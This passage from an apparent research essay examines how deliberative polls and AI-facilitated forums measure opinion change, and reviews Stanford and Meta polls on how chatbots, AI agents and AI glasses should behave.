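The result is less surprising than it sounds, because a human facilitator in a deliberative poll does very little. Under the guidelines that Gelauff and colleagues summarise, facilitators may not give opinions, call for a show of hands, add information or correct false statements, and are advised to intervene as little as possible. Software that only runs the queue and the agenda follows most of these instructions automatically.

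Because of this restraint, neither kind of facilitator will contradict a participant in a forum on AI agents who claims that banks always refund fraudulent purchases. The group has to notice the mistake itself, then find the answer in the briefing or ask an expert. A facilitator with more freedom could correct her at once, but could also push the group towards his own opinion. The Finnish trial does not show whether software could replace someone in that role.

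The software tracks which of the prepared arguments a group has discussed least and can suggest one privately to a participant who has been quiet, whereas a human facilitator usually has to encourage a shy participant in front of everybody. These suggestions might be especially useful in a like-minded group, where members are unlikely to raise opposing arguments. The Finnish trial compared complete formats, so it cannot show how much the suggestions contributed.

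A human supervisor can step in when the software flags abusive language or somebody reports a problem. Early tests led the developers to choose a simple, visible queue, so participants could see why it was somebody else's turn. A weighted queue would have shared speaking time slightly more equally, which is closer to the equal voice that Habermas wanted.

Researchers have begun to test more ambitious uses of AI one at a time. In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe an experiment in Finland in spring 2026, in which about 400 university students discussed AI in higher education. The researchers separately varied whether AI helped participants learn about the topic and whether it helped integrate their views. Unlike a comparison between two complete platforms, this design can show which use of AI affects knowledge, attitudes or trust.

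Automated facilitation could also change who agrees to take part. In a survey experiment with 1,850 adults in Germany, people were less willing to join an online deliberation if they learned that AI would facilitate it, and they expected the discussion to be worse. Those with positive attitudes to AI were more willing than others. This would be a bigger problem for a forum on AI behaviour than for most others, because it would bias the sample on the subject under discussion. The Finnish trial would not reveal this, because the researchers compared people who had already joined.

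### Different issues under the same arrangement

In the two large polls in *Beyond Polarization*, participants who deliberated under the same arrangement converged on some issues and diverged on others, so the arrangement alone did not decide the direction of change. In Dallas, Democrats and Republicans moved closer on the minimum wage but not on the Green New Deal, although they discussed both in the same groups.

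Khan and Siu's students likewise moderated on economic proposals and became more extreme on some voting reforms, including ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. Students who knew little about ranked-choice voting may have started near the middle because they had no real opinion, so forming one would have moved them away from the middle.

Questions about AI agents are likely to produce the same mixture. Most people have some view on whether software should be allowed to spend their money, and may moderate it when they hear the other side. Fewer will have considered whether one agent should be allowed to delegate a purchase to another. On that question, many might answer 5 out of 10 before a forum and 2 or 8 afterwards. Measured polarisation would then rise even if the facilitator had done everything right.

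## How to tell improved opinion from mere change

A participant who answers 5 before a forum and 8 afterwards may have worked out what she thinks about AI agents, or she may have gone along with the group. In 2022 the political scientist Robert Luskin and colleagues proposed comparing her answers with the opinion she would hold, given her own values and interests, if she had unlimited information and time to reflect. The forum improves her opinion if it brings her closer to that view, whether she moves towards the other participants or away from them.

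Nobody can observe what someone would think with unlimited information, so researchers rely on indirect signs that an opinion has improved. Moderation is a popular one, although an opinion can also improve by becoming more extreme. Marina Lindell notes that people normally see moderation as the desirable result of deliberation because they assume that participants with extreme opinions have found merit in other positions. Suppose, however, that a briefing contained good evidence that hidden instructions on websites fool an AI agent in one purchase out of three. A participant who had rated how much freedom the agent should have at 2 out of 10 would have good reason to move to 0. If she moved to 5 to avoid conflict, the group's opinions might converge while hers got worse.

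### Knowledge and the other side's reasons

Knowledge is easier to check, because an organiser can give everyone the same factual quiz before and after deliberation. The quiz should include facts that are awkward for each side. Otherwise, someone like Ana, who learned only arguments for the view she already held, would get full marks.

An organiser could also ask participants for the strongest reason against their own view, then ask people who hold the opposing view whether the answer is fair. This would detect improvement even in people whose ratings had not changed.

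The experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* measured participants' understanding of the policy and of their opponents separately from the positions they took. It also measured certainty, which can rise without any improvement in judgement.

### Whether preferences fit reasons

A change of opinion is weak evidence of good deliberation, because the one-sided discussions Sunstein described also change opinions. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *How Deliberation Happens* and propose a different test. If a group has reasoned well together, any two members should agree on policy roughly as much as they agree on the reasons for it.

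*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures how consistently participants' policy preferences fit their stated reasons. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue and rank a smaller number of policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings, each running from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones. Suppose two members of a forum on AI agents both fear fraud and neither minds prompts, so their ratings correlate at 0.8. If their rankings correlate at 0.7, their preferences fit their reasons, but if their rankings correlate at −0.5, at least one of them prefers policies that the stated reasons do not explain. Researchers combine the gaps between the two correlations for all pairs into one score, which reaches 1 when every pair is perfectly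 consistent.

Niemeyer and colleagues studied 19 forums, including a citizens' jury on a track through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Jurors rated statements such as "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas" and ranked five options, from closing the track to sealing it with bitumen. The index rose in the vast majority of the forums, and it rose most where organisers had first spent time building the group and its norms of discussion. Where organisers had not done this and the issue was complex, planning for the forum to influence policy directly may have made participants reason less well. A developer that promises to act on a forum's advice should therefore not assume that the promise will improve the discussion.

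The index measures consistency, so a group can score well and still be wrong. For example, a forum could score well if everyone in it wrongly believed that banks always refund fraudulent purchases and ranked the options accordingly. The score also depends on the questionnaire. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) stresses that the lists of reasons and policies have to be complete. If a blind participant opposes frequent prompts because they are hard for him to check, but no statement mentions accessibility, his ranking may look inconsistent only because the list is incomplete.

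Careless answers can also distort the score. Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, simulated people who answered entirely at random. Their correlations were all close to zero, so the gaps between them were small and the standard formula scored them as consistent. Groups of 30 random respondents scored 0.39 on average. Groups of 100 scored 0.68, higher than the 0.54 that a real forum in Winterthur, Switzerland, scored after deliberating. Veri's correction gives less weight to pairs of correlations near zero, which lowers the score for 100 random respondents to −0.09. It left the conclusions about five real forums essentially unchanged, including the large increase in Winterthur's score.

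### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Deliberation may also help people to see a question in the same terms while they still disagree about the answer. Consider three rules for an AI agent: it always asks before spending, it asks above a limit, or it never asks. Suppose a forum splits into three equal camps:

| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Always | Limit | Never |
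| Moderate | Limit | Never | Always |
| All-or-nothing | Never | Always | Limit |

Two of the three camps prefer "always" to "limit", two prefer "limit" to "never", and two prefer "never" to "always". Each rule loses to one of the others, so an organiser who held the votes one after another could decide the winner by choosing the order of the votes. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

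The all-or-nothing camp creates the cycle by ranking the middle option last. If its members ranked the rules "never", "limit", "always", then "limit" would beat each alternative by two to one. Everyone's preferences would then be single-peaked, which means that the options have a left-to-right order in which each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. When preferences are single-peaked on the same order, majorities cannot form a cycle, and with an odd number of people the median member's favourite wins.

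List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, looked for this effect in nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues. For each issue, they measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on the same ordering of the options. That share rose by ten percentage points on average, and by 14 points on issues that had received little public attention. On one of these, how towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue, it rose from 52% to 80%. On three prominent issues, including whether Australia should replace the Queen as head of state, it hardly changed on average.

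Participants' agreement on a first choice increased on only four of the 13 issues. In a poll for one Texas electricity company, the most popular policy's share of first choices fell from 72% to 35%, while the share of participants with single-peaked preferences rose from 37% to 50%. Their average score on a short factual quiz also rose from 40% to 69%. An organiser who measured improvement by consensus would have judged this poll a failure.

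Preferences could also line up because participants copied the rankings of politicians they trusted. List and colleagues tested this on the ten issues for which they had enough quiz questions. The share with single-peaked preferences rose by 15 percentage points among participants who knew the most at the end, and by 5 among the rest. This fits the idea that learning contributed, although the better-informed participants may have differed in other ways.

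The organiser can also create the common order. If a briefing on AI agents presents every option as a point on a scale from less freedom to more, participants may adopt that scale. But someone in the all-or-nothing camp could have a good reason for her ranking, such as a fear that a spending limit would lead people to stop checking their accounts. If discussion made her drop that ranking without anyone answering her reason, the group's preferences would become more orderly even though hers had become less considered.

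### Three measures of opinion change

Most consultations collect only ratings, so researchers often have to judge a discussion by comparing the ratings from before and after it. In *Beyond Polarization* (January 2026), Mohak Goyal and colleagues use three measures together. To see how the measures differ, suppose two groups of five people rate how free an AI agent should be to spend money. Both groups start with the same ratings, but their ratings change in different ways.

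| Rating before | Rating after, group A | Rating after, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 7 | 5 |

**Variance change** measures whether opinions became more or less spread out. The variance is the sum of each person's squared distance from the average, divided by the number of people minus one. Both groups start with an average of 5 and a variance of (16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16) / 4 = 10. Both end with the ratings 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, in some order, so the variance in each group falls by 75% to (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 2.5.

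**Mean reversion** measures whether people who started with high ratings tended to lower them and people who started with low ratings tended to raise them. It is the correlation between starting ratings and changes in rating, with the sign reversed. In group A it is exactly 1, because everyone moved halfway towards the average. In group B it is about 0.9, so this measure barely distinguishes the groups either.

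**Kendall's tau** measures how well people kept their order. A pair of people keeps its order if the one with the higher rating before still has the higher rating after. Tau is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse, divided by the total number of pairs. Five people make ten pairs. In group A all ten keep their order, so tau is (10 − 0) / 10 = 1. In group B five keep their order and five reverse, so tau is (5 − 5) / 10 = 0.

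Opinion mixing is change in this rank order, so a lower tau means more mixing. Goyal and colleagues argue that conformity would produce group A's pattern, while group B's suggests that people reconsidered. The member of group B who started out most cautious ended on the permissive side, and the two who started out most permissive ended at 4 and 5. The same distinction applies when opinions diverge. Variance could rise because everyone's existing view became more extreme, or because some supporters developed doubts while some sceptics were persuaded.

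However, tau does not measure improvement. If everyone in a forum learned about hidden instructions and lowered their rating by two points, tau would be 1, even though every participant's opinion might have improved. If the members of group B had chosen their final ratings at random, tau could easily be 0.

### Two online polls run with Meta

Goyal and colleagues applied these measures to two deliberative polls that Stanford ran on its online platform with Meta. The 2022 poll covered bullying and safety in the metaverse, Meta's name for shared virtual spaces, and took place in 32 countries and 19 languages. The 2023 poll covered generative AI and took place in four countries. Participants rated proposals from 0 to 10 or answered "no opinion". The control groups took both surveys but received no briefing and didn't take part in the discussions.

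| | 2022, deliberators | 2022, controls | 2023, deliberators | 2023, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who completed both surveys | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Median tau | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 (39%) | 2 of 71 (3%) | 4 of 44 (9%) | 1 of 44 (2%) |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Median mean reversion | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |
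| "No opinion" answers, before and after | 7.3% → 3.3% | 9.4% → 7.6% | 9.2% → 5.9% | 8.3% → 8.2% |

Tau was lower among deliberators than among controls on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of the 44 in 2023, but the difference was small. On a typical question in 2022, about 38 of every 100 pairs of deliberators changed order, compared with 35 in the control group. In 2023 it was about 34, compared with 31. (These counts include tied ratings, which the researchers separated at random.) Most of the reordering seen among deliberators therefore also occurred in the control group, whose members had only taken the same survey twice.

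The variance results help explain why earlier studies of polarisation conflict. In 2022 deliberators typically converged slightly less than the control group, and in 2023 they converged slightly more. In both years, the change in variance differed more from question to question among deliberators than among controls, and in 2022 its spread was three times as large. A researcher who had asked about only a few of the 71 proposals could have concluded either that the forum united people or that it divided them.

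"No opinion" answers fell much more among people who deliberated than in the control groups, which suggests that deliberation helped some people form an opinion but does not show that the opinion was a good one. The other measures for each question exclude anyone who answered "no opinion" to it in either survey, so they describe only people who gave a number both times.

### Other explanations for the reordering

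Random answering lowers tau and raises mean reversion. If people chose both of their ratings at random, mean reversion would be about 0.71. Comparing deliberators with a control group solves this problem only if both groups answered equally carefully. Deliberators took their second survey at the end of a long event. If they were tired, their answers would have been noisier, which would have lowered tau and raised mean reversion even if nobody had reconsidered their views.

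The same people answered all 69 questions, so the consistency across them is weaker evidence than 69 independent results would be. A slight loss of concentration would have lowered tau on nearly every question. But that would not easily explain why variance rose on some proposals and fell on others, so at least some of the change probably reflected the subject under discussion. A third survey a few weeks later would help show whether deliberators had formed firmer opinions. If they had, their second and third answers should agree more closely than the control group's.

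Tau would also fall if people who started with no real opinion formed one, as Khan and Siu's students may have done on ranked-choice voting. Lindell cites studies in which people who know less change their opinions more, as this explanation predicts.

Conformity could lower tau too, although Goyal and colleagues associate conformity with a stable order. They calculate tau across all participants, who deliberated in many separate rooms. Suppose one person starts at 4 in a room of enthusiasts and another starts at 5 in a room of sceptics. If each gives in to the majority, they might end at 7 and 3. Their order would then be reversed, which would be counted as mixing even though neither responded to a reason. Calculating tau within each room would show whether participants kept their order relative to the people they talked to.

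Finally, unlike Minozzi and colleagues' immigration experiment, neither Meta poll had a group that received the briefing without the discussion, so the discussion may have contributed little to the reordering.

### What participants said to one another

To find out what might drive changes of opinion, Goyal and colleagues examined the transcripts of a third event, Shaping Our Future, held online in 2021 with 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions. It appears to be the student event that Khan and Siu studied. The 617 participants, split into 116 groups, discussed eight proposals, including a wealth tax and ranked-choice voting. There was no control group.

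Two OpenAI language models scored 6,232 statements. GPT-4 rated each for justification and novelty from 1 to 5, and GPT-4o rated whether the speaker opposed the proposal (0), was neutral (1) or supported it (2). To check the support scores, four graduate students rated 40 of the statements. All four agreed on only 15 of them, but when each student was compared with the other three, GPT-4o's ratings were usually at least as close to those three as the student's were.

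The researchers then calculated averages for each proposal in each room, which gave 460 cases, and compared them with the change in the room's average opinion. They adjusted for the room's starting opinion, the length of the discussion and which proposal was discussed. Expressed support showed the clearest pattern. Where statements averaged 1.5 instead of 1 on this measure, the room's average opinion moved about 0.8 points further in favour of the proposal.

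This pattern alone could reflect persuasion or conformity, since people might follow the majority without weighing what it says. Speakers might also have made up their minds after reading the briefing and then said so in the discussion. To reduce the second problem, Goyal and colleagues looked separately at people who said nothing about a proposal, on average 28% of those in the room. Their opinions also moved towards the view others had expressed, by about three-quarters as much. This makes it more likely that listening changed people's minds, but it doesn't rule out conformity, since people can conform just as easily without speaking.

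The findings on justification offer more support for the idea that reasons drove the change. The link between expressed support and opinion change was stronger in rooms where people justified their statements more. A one-point increase in support went with a shift of 1.6 points when justification was average, and about 2.1 points when justification was one point higher. Novelty made no significant difference. Goyal and colleagues conclude that facilitators should encourage people to give reasons instead of concentrating on new information.

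Their measure of justification is narrower than the usual meaning of the word, because the model scored whether a statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". The carer's story about the app that emptied her mother's account would score well, while a careful argument about incentives with no example might score badly. The result is therefore equally consistent with people responding to good reasons and with vivid stories persuading them more than they should.

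The null result for novelty is also hard to interpret. The theory of argument pooling predicts that new arguments matter most, but the briefing had already given participants the main arguments on each side, so a statement that was new to the conversation may not have been new to anyone listening. The researchers suggest that their measure of novelty may need revising. They also stress that the analysis is observational. A stronger test would assign some rooms at random to a facilitator who asks for reasons, then compare participants' opinions, knowledge and understanding of opponents with those of participants in other rooms.

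### Pressure inside small groups

In their 2022 study, Luskin and colleagues looked for three changes that social pressure should produce, rather than for signs of good reasoning. These were group polarisation; homogenisation, in which opinions within a group become more alike; and domination, in which the group's average moves towards the starting opinion of its more advantaged members, meaning men or people with more education or income.

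Most groups should show all three if their members mainly seek approval and defer to confident speakers. If members mainly weigh arguments, there is no general reason to expect any of them, because the best arguments will unite some groups and divide others.

The study covered 21 deliberative polls, five of them online, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Counting each group's discussion of each issue separately gave 2,601 cases. Opinions became more alike in about 60% of cases, but the typical distance from the group average (the standard deviation) shrank by only 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Groups polarised in 45% of cases, but on average groups moved 0.22 points towards the middle. They moved towards the views of their advantaged members slightly less than half the time.

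Individual ratings changed by about two points on average, but not in the directions that social pressure would predict. The result on domination is fairly encouraging in light of Sanders's objection, because it suggests that people who speak less in a deliberative poll do not usually end up adopting the views of those who speak more. But if confident members talked the others out of changing their minds, the group's average would stay the same and the researchers would record no domination.

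Luskin and colleagues, who included Fishkin, conclude that participants were largely weighing the merits. The evidence supports the more modest claim that deliberative polls do not systematically distort opinion in these three ways. The researchers compared groups before and after deliberation but did not subtract the drift towards the middle that occurs when people just repeat a survey. That drift could explain some of the slight moderation and homogenisation, and might hide a small amount of polarisation.

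An average near zero is also a poor guide to any particular group. Nearly half the cases involved some polarisation, but other groups moved the other way and offset it in the average. A developer that consulted hundreds of small groups could expect many such movements to cancel out. If it convened only three groups to discuss spending limits for AI agents, all three might happen to move in the same direction, and the developer could mistake the result for the public's considered opinion.

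## Deliberative polls on how AI should behave

Between October 2023 and November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held five deliberative polls on AI. Meta helped to organise the four about how AI products should behave. The fifth was about a state law.

| Event | Date | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum on generative AI | October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should treat users |
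| Meta forum on generative AI | October 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Personalised AI agents |
| National Deliberation on AI Policies | October 2025 | 202 across the United States and 52 in Colorado | Colorado's AI law |
| Industry-Wide Forum | November 2025 | 503 in India and the United States | What agents should do, and with what safeguards |
| Meta forum on wearables | November 2025 | About 550 in India and the United States | Glasses with a built-in AI assistant |

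*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives before, after and control figures for the 2023 forum in each country. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people, and a third said they would be interested in online discussions. The organisers invited most of those interested to a weekend event on 38 proposals, and 1,545 attended. They kept others as a control group, 1,108 of whom completed both surveys.

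YouGov weighted the answers by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and Chang and colleagues conclude that the results apply to each country's general population. That conclusion is too strong, because these weights cannot correct for interest in the subject. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

### Reminders and memory

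In 2023 the organisers asked a question similar to the dispute over approval prompts: how often should a chatbot remind people that they are talking to a machine? The share of American participants who wanted a reminder with every answer fell from 34% before the forum to 19% afterwards. Support for occasional reminders rose from 27% to 37%, and for a single notice at registration from 30% to 39%. In Spain, the share who wanted a reminder every time fell from 22% to 6%. Participants may have concluded, as OpenAI did about approval prompts, that people stop noticing a message they see constantly.

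In both countries the change was significant compared with the control group. But the American participants already wanted more frequent reminders than the control group before the discussion, and this was the only proposal on which the two American groups differed significantly at that point. If that difference was partly due to chance, it would have shrunk in a second survey even without any discussion.

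Participants rated most of the other proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). One proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service, even if the person doesn't know. Support fell in all four countries:

| Country | Participants, before and after | Controls, before and after | Difference between the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | −1.15 |
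| Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | 4.43 → 3.98 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | 5.04 → 4.34 | 5.07 → 4.85 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |

The share of Americans opposed to the proposal rose from 36% to 52%. Reporting the first column without the control column would be misleading, because in Germany the fall was about half as large among people who had only answered the survey twice.

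Another version of the proposal added two conditions, that the user knows about it and can see and delete the history. Support started at around 7 or 8 and rose in every country, and the rise was significant compared with the control group everywhere but Germany. The American result is less impressive because the forum only brought participants to the level of support the control group already had. Participants went from 6.98 to 7.50, while the control group went from 7.49 to 7.50.

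Chang and colleagues compare the two groups on 36 proposals in each of four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. The difference is significant in thirty of them: eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the forum very probably had some effect. But the largest difference was the 1.15 points in Brazil, and most were around half a point. Some party averages in Dallas moved by two or three points, although the researchers there were reporting on the most divisive proposals.

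Some of the 30 are also doubtful. The largest German effect, of about one point, concerned whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own national organisations. German participants' scores rose from 5.32 to 5.80, while the control group's fell from 6.02 to 5.49. The two German groups had differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event, including this one. If two groups differ by chance at the start and then move towards each other, the calculation treats both movements as effects of the forum.

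### Countries that moved in opposite directions

Participants in different countries sometimes drew opposite conclusions. The organisers asked whether designers should make chatbots human-like. In Spain, the average response rose from 4.80 to 5.57, and in Germany it fell from 5.20 to 4.77. Spain therefore started below Germany and ended above it, and the gap between them doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 points. The averages in Brazil and the United States hardly changed. Chang and colleagues give no control figures for this question, so the size of deliberation's effect is uncertain.

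The countries diverged without quarrelling, since each deliberated separately in its own language. No German participant heard the arguments that persuaded people in Spain. The separation resembles the earlier example of cautious and permissive groups in separate rooms. After the forum, a company would have had more trouble justifying a single worldwide default than before it.

Spain and Germany disagreed less than their answers to the general question suggested. When the proposal specified that users would know they were talking to a machine, participants in both countries ended in favour of making chatbots as human-like as possible, with scores of 6.27 in Spain and 5.96 in Germany. When it specified that users would not know, participants in both countries were firmly opposed. Some of the Germans who answered "no" to the general question may have been objecting to deception.

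Views in two countries can also become closer when they move in opposite directions. Another proposal was that chatbots should draw on the perspectives of international organisations even where these conflict with local ones. Support fell from 7.49 to 6.77 in Brazil and rose from 5.97 to 6.28 in Spain, and both changes were significant compared with the control groups. The gap between the two countries shrank from about 1.5 points to 0.5. Organisers could not distinguish this from divergence by looking only at the direction of change.

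### Agents that remember, and agents that ask

Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants supported AI agents that remember earlier conversations, as long as users know about it and can control it. They also liked agents that ask clarifying questions, and preferred agents adapted to their region to standardised ones. Participants in four other countries had favoured almost the same conditions on memory a year earlier, so the memory finding is one of the better-supported in the series.

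Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025. Participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, and wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also favoured agents that adapt to their culture but, according to Meta, preferred an agent to ask about their norms instead of guessing from their location or language. A developer that had read only the 2024 result might have built an agent that guesses.

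Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. It also promises open reports and recommendations for the whole industry from its work on the adoption of AI agents.

The poll on Colorado's law had a different purpose, because a legislature can impose its conclusions on companies. The law covers algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as employment, health care and housing. It does not cover chatbots. Government Technology reports that the law would require developers to protect consumers from foreseeable risks, and that legislators postponed enforcement from February to the end of June 2026.

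The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado, and the lab published its conclusions in a separate final report. Colorado had only 52 participants, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a result of 60% in favour could still occur if most people in the state were against. The national sample of 202 has a margin of about seven points, but most of its members will not be subject to the Colorado law.

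### Glasses that ask before recording

The forum on wearables included a proposal on which opinion did not move at all. Participants considered three ways in which AI glasses might decide what to photograph or record. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives these figures for the 319 American participants:

| Proposal | Average, before and after | Support | Oppose | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
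| The glasses decide for themselves when to record | 3.12 → 2.35 | 18% → 16% | 55% → 73% | 13% → 4% |
| The glasses choose what to record but ask me first | 5.57 → 5.61 | 41% → 46% | 29% → 33% | 15% → 4% |
| The glasses record only when I tell them to | 7.95 → 8.59 | 73% → 86% | 9% → 3% | 10% → 2% |

Participants became clearly more opposed to glasses that act on their own and clearly more favourable to glasses that wait for an instruction. The average view of glasses that ask first did not change (p = 0.865). Support for these glasses and opposition to them both grew a little, because people who had expressed no opinion split between the two sides.

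Chang and colleagues argue that opinions that stay the same during a forum deserve as much attention as those that change, because participants have kept them after hearing the arguments against them. But the average opinion would also stay the same if nobody had thought about the question, so the organiser needs other evidence that participants considered it.

The result also complicates the Collective Intelligence Project's finding that most people want AI agents to ask first when the stakes are high. Here fewer than half supported glasses that ask first, probably because the organisers also offered a stricter option. A forum on spending by AI agents could test this by offering "the agent buys only what I have told it to buy" alongside "ask every time" and "ask above a limit". Participants might then see approving each purchase as a compromise instead of the cautious choice.

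The organisers also asked participants to imagine that ten years had passed and many people wore AI glasses. Support for glasses that ask first fell from 47% to 41% in this version but rose in the version about the present. Neither change in the average was significant, so this is weak evidence of a framing effect. Participants strongly preferred full user control in both versions.

The results do not include control group figures from after the event. The lab used the control group to check that participants were typical beforehand, and found significant differences on only two proposals. But both large shifts were away from the middle of the scale, so the usual drift in repeated surveys probably does not explain them.

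### Whether findings from partisan issues carry over

Much of the evidence that deliberation reduces polarisation comes from issues on which two parties had already taken sides, as in Dallas. If people have no settled position on AI, there is less of a gap to close, so those results may be a poor guide.

The published comparisons cannot show whether Republicans and Democrats differed on AI, or whether discussion brought them together, because they do not compare participants by party. Chang and colleagues' analysis of the 2023 forum and the American report on wearables both compare participants by gender, age and education. The first also compares them by use of chatbots, and the second by type of neighbourhood.

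In 2023, the groups closest to opposing camps were chatbot users and non-users. Non-users were generally more cautious, for example about letting chatbots say offensive things. Chang and colleagues report that the gaps had usually narrowed after the forum, with each side moving towards the other. This resembles the result from Dallas, although the division here was not between parties.

The wearables forum had less consistent results. Urban, suburban and rural residents differed significantly on ten proposals before the forum and on only two afterwards, but the number of proposals with significant differences by education rose from one to seven. That increase could easily be noise, because people who had not finished high school made up 4% of the sample, or about 14 people, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found no significant difference when it compared any two educational groups.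 Still, the result does not support a general claim that discussion brings social groups together on AI.

National averages also moved differently from those of the parties in Dallas. Of the 30 significant results in 2023, 28 were for proposals rated on the 0-to-10 scale. In 21 of these, the country's average moved further in the direction it already leaned. In four, it moved back towards the middle. In the other three, all on the secret use of past conversations, it crossed from slight support to opposition. The large shifts on AI glasses were also in the direction the average already leaned.

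This is the kind of movement Sunstein described, although his theory is about small groups and these are averages for whole countries. One plausible reason is that random selection reproduces the public's existing leaning. Almost three-quarters of Americans wanted control over their glasses before any discussion, so most groups probably leaned that way. The Dallas groups, by contrast, included many members of each party.

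Another possible explanation is that participants' opinions were weak to begin with. Before the 2023 forum, 24% of American participants had no opinion on whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should refuse questions on other subjects. A rise such as Spain's on this proposal, from 5.5 to 6.4, may just come from people forming a first opinion, as with Khan and Siu's students on ranked-choice voting. If the political parties later adopt opposing positions on AI, more participants will arrive with firm views, and the results from Dallas should become more relevant.

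### How much the briefing steers

People with weak opinions should be easier to persuade, so whoever writes the briefing has more power. One pattern in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's polls is consistent with this. In its comparison of ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose in every sample, by between 1 point in South Africa and about 12 in Turkey. Nesta's workshops in Britain also made people more favourable to AI.

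This effect doesn't prove that the briefing was slanted, although a company that sells AI would welcome it. Participants had spent a weekend on a platform that uses AI, and some had tried a chatbot because of the invitation. In the United States, the share who had ever used one rose from 60% to 71% over the 2023 forum, but the lab gives no control figures, so some of the increase may have occurred without the forum. Familiarity with AI might have made participants more positive whatever the briefing contained.

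Among participants in 2023, agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data also rose by about 11 points in Spain and the United States, and concern about privacy and data security rose by almost 10 points in Germany. A briefing designed to sell chatbots would probably not have had these effects.

The share of American participants who were positive about AI's effect on their lives rose during deliberation from 50% to 54% in 2023, and from 38% to 47% in 2025. The 2025 participants were therefore less positive after deliberating than the 2023 participants had been beforehand. The samples contained different people, but the comparison suggests that a forum's findings about AI can go out of date within two years.

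Gains in knowledge were uneven. After the wearables forum, 79% of American participants could identify a correct description of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, up from 51%. But only 13% knew what kind of data language models learn from, up from 12%. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab concludes that deliberation clarified definitions without necessarily improving people's understanding of how AI works. This level of knowledge is enough for a considered opinion on whether glasses should record strangers, but it is a weaker basis for judging a technical safeguard, such as whether an agent can reliably recognise hidden instructions on a website.

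### Who chooses the questions

A company that listens to the public only to make a product easier to sell is acting strategically in Habermas's sense, however fair the discussion is. Outsiders can see what the company does but not its motives. The Living Library, a site that collects research on governance, describes a technical paper by Malkin and Alnemr on deliberative projects driven by large technology companies. They examine the context in which companies commissioned the projects and each project's purpose, remit and outcomes. They also relate the projects to the wider aims of deliberative democracy. Their approach is useful because a company can influence a project at any of these stages without interfering in the discussion itself.

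Meta has commercial reasons to care about most of the subjects. It makes AI glasses and chatbots, and personalised services depend on data about users. In the Industry-Wide Forum, PayPal processes payments and DoorDash delivers orders, so both could gain if people let agents buy things for them. Involving six companies makes it harder for any one to tilt the agenda towards its own product, but it doesn't help with an interest that all six share, such as the wider use of agents.

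Meta also has a large say in the forums' scope. Chang and colleagues note that Meta selected the four countries for the 2023 forum. The company looks for topics that are significant, difficult and broad. A broad topic concerns a whole category of decisions and "not just a single product". This criterion is reasonable, because a minor product feature would not justify a weekend of participants' time. But it also means that participants rarely judge a decision Meta is about to make, and that outsiders can rarely check whether Meta followed the participants' advice.

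The choice of proposals affects what a company can later claim. In 2023, after deliberating, 71% of American participants favoured letting chatbots use people's online activity to personalise answers, with their permission. But 65% also favoured giving priority to standardised answers that use no such data, so at least 35% must have supported both. They may have wanted standardised answers by default and personalisation as an option, which is how Chang and colleagues interpret the results. A company could still cite the 71% alone as demand for personalisation, and a privacy campaigner could cite the 65% as demand for chatbots without it.

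Meta interprets the 2024 results as broad support for "a vision for personalized AI" and links them to its expectation of "personal superintelligence". Participants supported personalisation, provided it came with transparency and user control. They had not deliberated on whether Meta should build superintelligence, so the forum gives that plan no authority.

The list of options can also leave out people affected by the decision. Participants could support letting wearers, companies, governments or the AI assistant decide how AI glasses are used in public, or having no rules. None of these five options gave a say to the people being recorded. Participants noticed the problem, and one objected that constant recording would "disrespect other people that may not want to be captured". After deliberation, 68% supported leaving the decision to wearers, guided by social norms, while 65% opposed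 having no rules. An option requiring bystanders' consent might have attracted many who gave both answers.

### What the safeguards cover

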